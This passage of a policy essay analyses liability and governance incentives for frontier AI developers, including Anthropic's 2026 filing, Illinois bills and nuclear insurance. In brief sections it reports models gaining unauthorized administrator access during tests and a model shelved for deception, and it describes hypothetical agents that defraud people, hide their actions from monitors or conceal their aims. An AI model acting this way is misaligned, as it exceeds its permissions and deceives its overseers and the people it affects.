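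The result changes if a delay means Anthropic is no longer among the leading developers. If falling behind cut the company's value by a fifth, the owners would lose $300 billion, and they would accept the delay only if it reduced the risk by at least 20 percentage points. Society would need a reduction of at most 6 points, and probably far less, because much of the $300 billion would be business that moved to a rival.

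Anthropic told investors that it fears this larger loss. Mills reports that the company acknowledged that its success depends heavily on developing the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also warned that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release when tests show a need for more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position.

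A long enough pause could bankrupt Anthropic by itself. Spread evenly over twenty years, its computing commitments come to about $45 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at an annual rate of $68 billion. If customers left during a pause, it would still owe this money. Shareholders lose everything in a bankruptcy, whatever the cause, so owners who expected a pause to bankrupt the company would have no financial reason to fear a catastrophe more than the pause.

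Anthropic is not close to that point. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the share sale. With the proceeds, that would cover about five years of average commitments, though actual payments may vary from year to year. On these rough figures the company could survive a one-year pause, and the obstacle is what its rivals would do in the meantime.

Smaller safety measures cost money too. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion that a company with perfect screening would have had to refuse.

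### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are about risk. In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The sentence is cautious, because it reports these concerns without giving the company's own view of the odds. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

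Dario Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Other warnings are more concrete. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. It wrote that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

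Anthropic also admitted that its models' abilities may improve faster than it can develop and check safety measures. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, a disaster becomes possible exactly when a company is in that position.

Anthropic described the consequences mostly as harm to its own business: legal liability, regulatory expenses and the loss of customers' trust. It warned that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm. In effect, it told investors that it could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed.

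In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing lists job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as possible costs to Anthropic but leaves out the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover matters such as whether the people who supervise AI systems have the time and authority to overrule them.

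Part of this criticism is unfair to Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors what they might lose, and every other company's does the same. That purpose also makes the filing useful here. It lists many harms that Anthropic might have to pay for, so it describes the company's internalized share. It would leave out a harm that fell entirely on strangers and never led to a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer.

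Anthropic warned in its filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation." The worry is reasonable, since a victim's lawyer could use such statements to argue that the company knew of the danger. Lawsuits therefore give a developer a reason to take care, but also a reason to keep quiet about the risks it finds. Both reasons grow stronger as the damages a court might award increase. Those damages depend on liability rules like the ones a 2026 Illinois bill proposed to change.

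The stock market can discourage accidents that would ruin one company, but it offers almost no protection against accidents that would kill everyone. Investors who think Anthropic may go bankrupt can buy government bonds instead, and if many do, the share price falls. But bonds would also be worthless if Anthropic killed everyone, so investors who fear that gain nothing by switching. Even an investor who accepted Amodei's 25% estimate would have little financial reason to discount Anthropic's shares for that risk more than a supermarket's.

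### Who could choose safety over profit

Anthropic has tried to change its own payoff by giving power to people who need not maximize profit. It did this through its legal form, a trust, and a special class of founders' shares. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes all three.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If Amodei held back a profitable model for safety's sake, the company's legal form would help the directors defend the decision against angry shareholders. But it doesn't force the directors to hold a model back, because they decide how to strike the balance. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the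 balancing requirement, so members of the public can't sue if they think Anthropic is moving too fast. Delaware also requires the company to report periodically to its shareholders on how it has served the people it affects, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than its results.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. If Amodei insisted on releasing a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, they could in principle install directors who would stop the release. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and the special shares they control carry no right to profits, so they would not lose money if the share price fell.

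Shortly before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats but had left one vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust and the shareholders had therefore chosen three directors each, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell how shareholders might dissolve it. Mowshowitz thinks the new structure lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and sees the trustees as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

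The trustees would therefore need employees on their side in a serious dispute, and many employees own shares. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees might not support them. In November 2023, the board of its nonprofit parent, which also had no duty to maximize profit, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

The founders hold the third source of control. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although the trust still picks its own directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure. Investors who bought stock in November cannot vote to replace the founders with people who would release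 models faster, but they also cannot vote to slow the founders down. The company's caution therefore depends on the judgment of seven people, who still face pressure from customers who can leave, computing bills, and employees who are paid partly in shares and watch the price.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so without losing their votes. The pledge reduces the money each founder would personally gain from racing, but it may change their incentives less than it seems, because a founder who hopes to fund good causes still has more to give if the company wins. The founders' voting control lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be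 amended.

### How the companies have behaved

Governance rules matter most when they make a company act against its commercial interests. Anthropic gave up government business in early 2026 by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so its leaders sometimes accept a loss on principle. But refusing one customer's terms didn't require Anthropic to stop building more capable models.

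Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safety measures it needs as its models become more dangerous, once included a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed that promise, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with regular reports on risk, review by outside experts in some cases, and goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. The company's decisions about delaying some of its work now depend partly on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

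The essay presents the rewrite as the end of a gradual retreat. In October 2024, Anthropic had replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered its rating from "moderate" to "weak". The essay notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step. The pattern is suggestive but proves little about motive, because the valuation was rising so fast that almost any change would have come at a higher one. It rose from $380 billion in the month of the rewrite to $1.5 trillion nine months later.

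Anthropic's stated reason is also partly sound, since a lone pause removes little danger if rivals carry on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a promise to go slowly for as long as a rival does can sustain a joint slowdown. But such a promise works only if the rival knows what would trigger it and believes the company will keep it. A nonbinding goal gives a rival much less to rely on. It also lets Anthropic judge for itself whether its competitors are being careful enough, at a time when it earns more by concluding that they aren't.

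Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the stock market filing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but it will take the further steps in a plan called Pacing the Frontier only if the whole industry does. The evaluators are a useful concession because they could show rivals that Anthropic had slowed down, and a joint slowdown needs that information.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports a more hopeful view. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission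 to do. OpenAI held it back because of concern for its reputation or its managers' own scruples, although no law required it to and Anthropic and Google were releasing new models at the time.

It was a fairly easy case, though. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so the flaw would have hurt OpenAI's own sales. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Owners' interests favor a delay like this even at low levels of risk. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that made it easier for a stranger to build a biological weapon. The company would lose sales by holding it back, while most of the benefit would go to others. OpenAI has also put off its stock market listing, so it has not yet had to defend a decision like this to public shareholders.

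Employees are another source of restraint, since they are hard to replace and many joined out of concern for safety. Anthropic warned investors that morale could fall and people could leave if staff felt it wasn't living up to its values. One of its researchers had just quit, in September 2026, accusing the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, and the resignation drew public attention to the danger. But Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of that month, and it completed its share sale two months later. A single resignation does a company little harm, but the threat of losing a whole research team would put much more pressure on it. Nobody has yet made that threat over the speed of development.

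Reputation and conscience seem strong enough to make a company delay a flawed model by a month or two. Anthropic's rewrite suggests they are too weak to hold a company to an open-ended pause while its rivals continue, and safety work might one day require such a pause.

Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to slow down. According to Rijo, it told investors in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety rules. When it meets that definition, it will have public shareholders, $895 billion of commitments and no binding promise to pause. The seven founders still have enough votes to slow down against the wishes of outside shareholders, and could use them if they judge that rivals would not take Anthropic's place.

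## The Illinois liability bill of 2026 and what lawsuits can deter

Accident victims sue under tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause and in the United States is mostly state law. If victims can make a developer pay for a catastrophe, the developer has to count their losses alongside its own, at least until its money runs out. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham proposed removing that threat for some of the worst disasters AI could cause. His Senate Bill 3444 offered frontier developers a liability shield, a law that frees a company from some damages claims, usually if it meets set conditions.

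### What Senate Bill 3444 would have changed

The liability shield in Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, was open to any company that had trained a "frontier model". A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

The shield applied to "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result from the model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

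News coverage often left out that last condition. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) described the shield as if it covered any disaster of that size. But the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagined would probably fall outside it, because a human directs it and uses none of those weapons. The shield would have covered a terrorist's engineered virus and an AI system that escaped human control and attacked a power grid by itself.

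To qualify, a company had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a company that was merely careless would have kept its protection.

The bill set no level of safety that the protocol had to reach. The company had to describe in a "high-level summary" how it tested its models, what results would worry it, and whether and how it used outside testers. It could apparently meet that last requirement by truthfully stating that it used none. It could black out trade secrets and skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A company with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by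 letting a federal agency test its models. Either would have brought some outside scrutiny, but companies were free to take the easier route of relying on their own documents.

The shield would have taken effect at a level of damage that Anthropic could still pay for in full, which is where lawsuits deter best. Anthropic could pay for a $1 billion disaster out of the $94 billion it raised in November, and on paper it could pay for a disaster hundreds of times larger. The shield would also have created an odd drop in liability, since a company whose AI caused $900 million of damage would owe all of it, while one whose AI caused $1.1 billion might owe nothing.

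Illinois has just under 4% of the US population, and its legislature cannot stop Californians from suing in California, so the bill's liability shield would have blocked only a small part of the claims after a nationwide disaster. The bill mattered more as a model for other legislatures. OpenAI told Fortune that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework".

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

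In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cited a Wired report that OpenAI had endorsed the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* noted that this was a change of approach, since OpenAI had mostly fought restrictive bills until then. A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

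Anthropic opposed the bill within days, calling the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter to liability for highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who favors strong liability, objected that companies would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

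In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. According to a report from the newsletter Transformer, reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), Niedermeyer explained that some people had taken OpenAI's silence on that provision as an endorsement. OpenAI said it had liked the bill's contribution to a coordinated approach to safety. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require companies to publish anything unless they wanted the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have done almost nothing.

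The bill missed its last deadline on May 22 and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Five days later the House passed a different bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0, after a 52–5 vote in the Senate. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026).

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for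 later ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $3 million every 23 minutes.

SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to the California State Senate. So neither company ended up supporting a law that would make it pay more after a catastrophe.

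A developer that considered only its own payoff would have wanted the liability shield, and OpenAI at first acted as if it did. Anthropic rejected the shield, perhaps from conviction and perhaps because its staff and customers care about its reputation for safety. OpenAI's later retreat suggests that reputation affects it too, although it gave up little by retreating, since experts had already told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

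### Negligence, strict liability and certification

Ordinary tort law mostly relies on negligence, under which a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The two rules affect different decisions.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system.

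The choice between negligence and strict liability matters in a race, where the dangerous choice is often to release a model early. A company could follow every established practice, release a model six months before anyone understood it, and owe nothing under negligence. Under strict liability it would owe the full damage, so it would have a reason to wait whenever waiting cost less than the damages it expected to pay. Strict liability also rewards a company for inventing better precautions, whereas under negligence a company isn't at fault for failing to use a technique that doesn't exist yet.

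An AI system can cause harm without anyone being negligent. Weil describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. The user could not have known it would do this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer pay in such a case if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. According to O'Melveny, under a related California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

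Before Ball questioned Anthropic's incentives in 2026, he had argued against relying on lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. He objects to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will be a similar foundation for everything else. He imagines apes who find a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and argues that nobody would sell the water if the spring's owner were liable for everything anyone did with intelligence.

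Weil answers this kind of worry by arguing that governments can directly subsidize the good AI does that developers can't charge for. Exempting developers from damages is a badly aimed subsidy because it also rewards the dangerous ones. Developers are also less like phone companies than the comparison suggests. A phone company doesn't listen to calls, but Ball lists detecting illicit requests among the safeguards that only a developer can provide. If developers had to pay for misuse, they would have a reason to get better at detecting those requests.

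Ball proposes to replace the lawsuits with certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and each developer could choose one and submit to yearly audits. A certified developer would be free from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, but would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Because developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a lax body's license, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection.

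The shield in SB 3444 looks similar to Ball's, but under that bill the developer wrote its own standard and nobody had to check whether it was adequate. The bill's shield also covered harm that a model causes on its own, for which Ball thinks developers should stay liable. Ball's shield, however, would apply to misuse of any size, including the small frauds and thefts that SB 3444 left to the courts.

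### When the company cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that under strict liability, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause spends too little on safety and takes on too much risky business. Negligence can do better, because a company that takes the care the court requires owes nothing. Avoiding the whole claim can be worth the cost of that care even to a company that could pay only part of the claim.

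Ryan Baker's version of Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, illustrates this. Baker's figures imply that each $20 million of safety spending cuts that chance by 90%, and that the right amount to spend is $35.2 million. Suppose a court knows this figure and rules that any company spending less is negligent.

A company worth $1.5 trillion that spends nothing on safety faces an expected loss of $150 million from ruin. Under strict liability, its cheapest plan is to spend $24.7 million on safety and accept a remaining expected loss of $8.7 million, for a total of $33.4 million. A negligence rule wouldn't lead it to take more care, because proper care would cost $35.2 million. But a company worth $2 trillion would take proper care under negligence, because its cheapest careless plan costs $35.9 million. In this example, negligence leads companies to take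 proper care once they are worth about 37% of the harm.

| Company's value | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence | Most it would pay to escape liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | $19.3 million | $19.3 million | $28.0 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $24.7 million | $24.7 million | $33.4 million |
| $2 trillion | $27.2 million | $35.2 million | $35.9 million |
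| $5 trillion | $35.2 million | $35.2 million | $43.9 million |

The last column supports Ball's case. If certification brought complete protection from liability and the certifying body set a standard that cost $33 million to meet, the $1.5 trillion company would accept it. The company would then spend $8 million more than strict liability could make it spend, and the remaining risk would fall by more than half. So liability protection can make a company safer, provided that the standard is demanding and someone checks that the company meets it. Under SB 3444, the same company could have gained its protection by producing two documents. Certification also depends on the liability it replaces, because the protection is worth paying for only if victims could otherwise sue.

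All of this assumes that the court or certifying body knows how much care is right. Nobody knows that for frontier AI. This favors strict liability, because a court applying it only has to measure the harm.

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil wants companies to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused one that no company or insurer could pay for, Weil wants juries to add punitive damages. These would come on top of compensation for the victims' losses and equal the expected cost of the larger disaster.

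In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the humans and the simpler AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each receives another $20 million.

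Suppose the company is worth $50 billion. Without the punitive damages, its expected loss from the larger disaster would be only 0.2% of its value, or $100 million. With them, it would take into account the full expected harm of $2 billion, and it could afford to pay.

But that sum is right only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten goes wrong in a small way first, the company expects to pay only $200 million when it decides to deploy, and the jury would have to award $20 billion to make it count the full $2 billion. If one in a hundred does, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. Weil's method lets lawsuits deter much larger harms than they otherwise could, but how much larger depends on how often small failures come before large ones.

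Weil concedes that the method works badly if small failures rarely precede catastrophic ones. An AI system that concealed its aims until it was powerful enough to succeed would give no warning. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, and the evidence so far supports that view. The four Anthropic models that gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests were caught while the damage was still small.

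American law is another obstacle to such awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom prove. A legislature could change that rule, but the Constitution also limits the size of an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the victim's actual loss would be acceptable. Weil's award is 200 times the loss, and nine times the loss would be only $90 million. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) supports larger awards. The Court upheld $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the likely harm was much easier to estimate than the harm from a 0.2% chance of catastrophe.

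Large awards for small failures would also give companies a reason to hide those failures or to settle quietly before a jury could assess the risk. Incident reporting of the kind Illinois now requires would make that harder.

### Extinction, reputation and slow courts

Although nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, defenders of liability argue that the threat of a lawsuit can still deter developers, because they decide whether to deploy while courts still function. David Tan's proposed penalty of 2D relies on this point. Weil likewise argues that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" shapes a company's decisions.

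The reply is correct, but an ordinary lawsuit still doesn't deter extinction. A company knows in advance that no court will sit after an extinction, so it expects no penalty beyond its own destruction. A penalty deters extinction only if someone collects it in a world that survives. Weil's punitive damages meet that condition, and so does Tan's deposit if the developer forfeits it for deploying without a safety certificate.

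Even without lawsuits, a developer may already fear a disaster that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion, because it would drive away customers and could lead governments to shut the company down. The fear of losing customers can deter harm to a company's own users, who can move to a competitor. But Weil notes that bystanders have no such power. Someone who catches an engineered disease was probably never a customer of the company whose model helped to design it.

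Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage to strangers, and the scandal would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business. The expected loss is $10 million for the strangers and $2 million for the developer. A $5 million repair would remove the danger. With a liability shield, the developer counts only its own $2 million and refuses the repair. Without the shield, it counts the full $12 million and pays for the repair. A government crackdown would add to the developer's losses, but much of it would also fall on rivals, so the developer would still bear only part of the cost of its carelessness.

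Courts are slow, and AI developers release several generations of models in the time a case takes. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit filed in 2024 over chatbots that allegedly misled a child into believing they were real people. In May 2025 a federal court allowed the product liability claims to go forward, which helped people who want chatbots treated as products but did not decide who was responsible. Ball adds that most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they set no precedent, and that only about half of the money paid out reaches the victims. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines is estimated to deliver 85%.

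Weil replies that legislators can write the rules before any disaster, and that companies will respond to them without waiting for a verdict. Legislators could also require companies to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that could neither find an insurer nor set aside enough of its own money could not release the model.

Causation is a harder problem, and strict liability doesn't remove it. Victims of an engineered virus would have to show which model the terrorist used and that it made a real difference, even though the terrorist might also have used a textbook. Ball fears that they would sue the richest company involved. He gives the example of Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business misused Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target.

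Tort law can hold a developer liable for disasters its own models cause, but none of these rules would hold it liable for making its rivals hurry, which causes much of the harm from racing. Weil imagines a case in which Meta publishes a powerful model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model causes a disaster. No court would hold Meta liable for that disaster.

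### A test in the Texas oil fields

The best evidence that rules about who pays for damage change what companies do comes from oil and gas. Drilling can pollute groundwater, and somebody has to plug a well when it runs dry. Small operators often went bankrupt before cleaning up and left the job to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring every operator to hold a surety bond, which guarantees that an insurer will pay the state if the operator doesn't clean up. Insurers charge risky operators more for a bond or refuse to sell them one.

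In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied the change. Operators had to show a bond when they renewed their yearly licenses, and renewal dates were spread across the year. He could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet, while both faced the same oil price.

About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed. The smallest 80% of the remaining firms cut their oil production by about 4% on average, and environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply. Boomhower argues that being able to leave cleanup costs unpaid had been a hidden subsidy. The largest firms barely changed, which fits this explanation because they could already pay for the damage they caused.

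The design is strong because the renewal dates were unrelated to how careful a firm was. It is less clear how well the result applies to AI. Wells run dry on a fairly predictable schedule, and Texas insurers had decades of records for setting prices. The bonds were also small, at most $250,000 for an operator with a hundred or more wells. Anthropic is far richer than any of those operators, but a $5 trillion disaster would exceed what it could pay, just as damage from a well can exceed what a small driller could pay, and insurers might be unable to cover such a loss. A bond for a few tens of billions of dollars seems possible if insurers pool their money or rival developers share the cost.

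### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction from SB 3444. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove either point, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to hand over evidence. The old directive let countries cap a company's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one allows no cap.

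It still lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a business that lost billions in a cyberattack would have to rely on national law. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defense. The defense could be easy to prove for a frontier model that its developers don't fully understand.

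The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims who sued for carelessness under national law by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Neither measure required developers to carry insurance, so if a disaster cost more than the company was worth, European victims could collect no more than American ones.

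## The Price–Anderson Act: shared liability and a public backstop for nuclear power

In 1957 the US Congress had to plan for a nuclear industry that could cause more damage than any company in it could pay for. A government study that year described a reactor accident that would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers together offered only $60 million of cover, and reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would not go ahead with so little insurance.

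Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act. Each operator bought the $60 million of insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped liability at the total, $560 million, which would have covered 8% of the property damage from the accident in the study. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, the cap was meant to attract private investment in nuclear power. The act has been in force for almost seventy years, and there has been one serious accident in that time, so it is the best-documented case of companies and a state sharing a catastrophic risk.

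### Who pays after a reactor accident

Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's original share. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the rest, whoever caused it. This payment, called a retrospective premium, can be up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the industry's total liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion.

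Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and operators owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait about four years to be paid in full.

The government backstop for losses above what private parties can pay is weaker than people often assume. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as a third layer of insurance, but the act commits Congress only to consider what further compensation victims need, and it names no source for the money. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, has passed $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately.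 Victims would depend on a vote in Congress for any compensation above that limit.

The arrangement suited almost everyone in the industry. Utilities knew the most they could lose. Manufacturers avoided lawsuits because reactor owners assume all liability to the public, even for accidents caused by design flaws. Insurers could exclude nuclear accidents from ordinary policies and sell nuclear coverage through a single pool, which charges an average of about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The public also benefited, because owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe radioactive release, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

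The Act has had one large test, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million of cover. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who evacuated and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The industry has never had to use the shared layer.

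Victims were paid quickly, but the act was designed for a different kind of accident. This one released little radiation, and most of the damage was to the plant. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, some fourteen times what the public received. The regulator then began requiring owners to insure their sites for cleanup, now for at least $1.06 billion.

### Why estimates of the subsidy differ so much

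Reactor owners don't pay for accident damage above the liability cap, so the cap is a subsidy that never appears in a budget. Its yearly value is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average damage above the cap in such an accident.

The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy in 1990 by combining insurers' prices for small losses with official estimates of the worst accident. Under the limits Congress set in 1988, they put it at $21.7 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected what they saw as an error in this calculation and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor.

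In today's money, the three estimates of the subsidy are about $66 million, $7 million and $0.9 million per reactor per year. A typical reactor might sell $400 million of electricity a year, so the subsidy is worth about 17%, 2% or 0.2% of its revenue, depending on the estimate.

The estimates differ because nobody can observe the probability of an accident that exceeds the liability cap. Suppose such accidents do an average of $100 billion of damage beyond the cap. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents that large, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If American reactors were as dangerous as the world average, the subsidy would be $10 million per reactor per year. If they were a hundred times safer, it would be $100,000. The American record is too short to show which figure is closer, because 95 reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such an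 accident, would have one about every thousand years.

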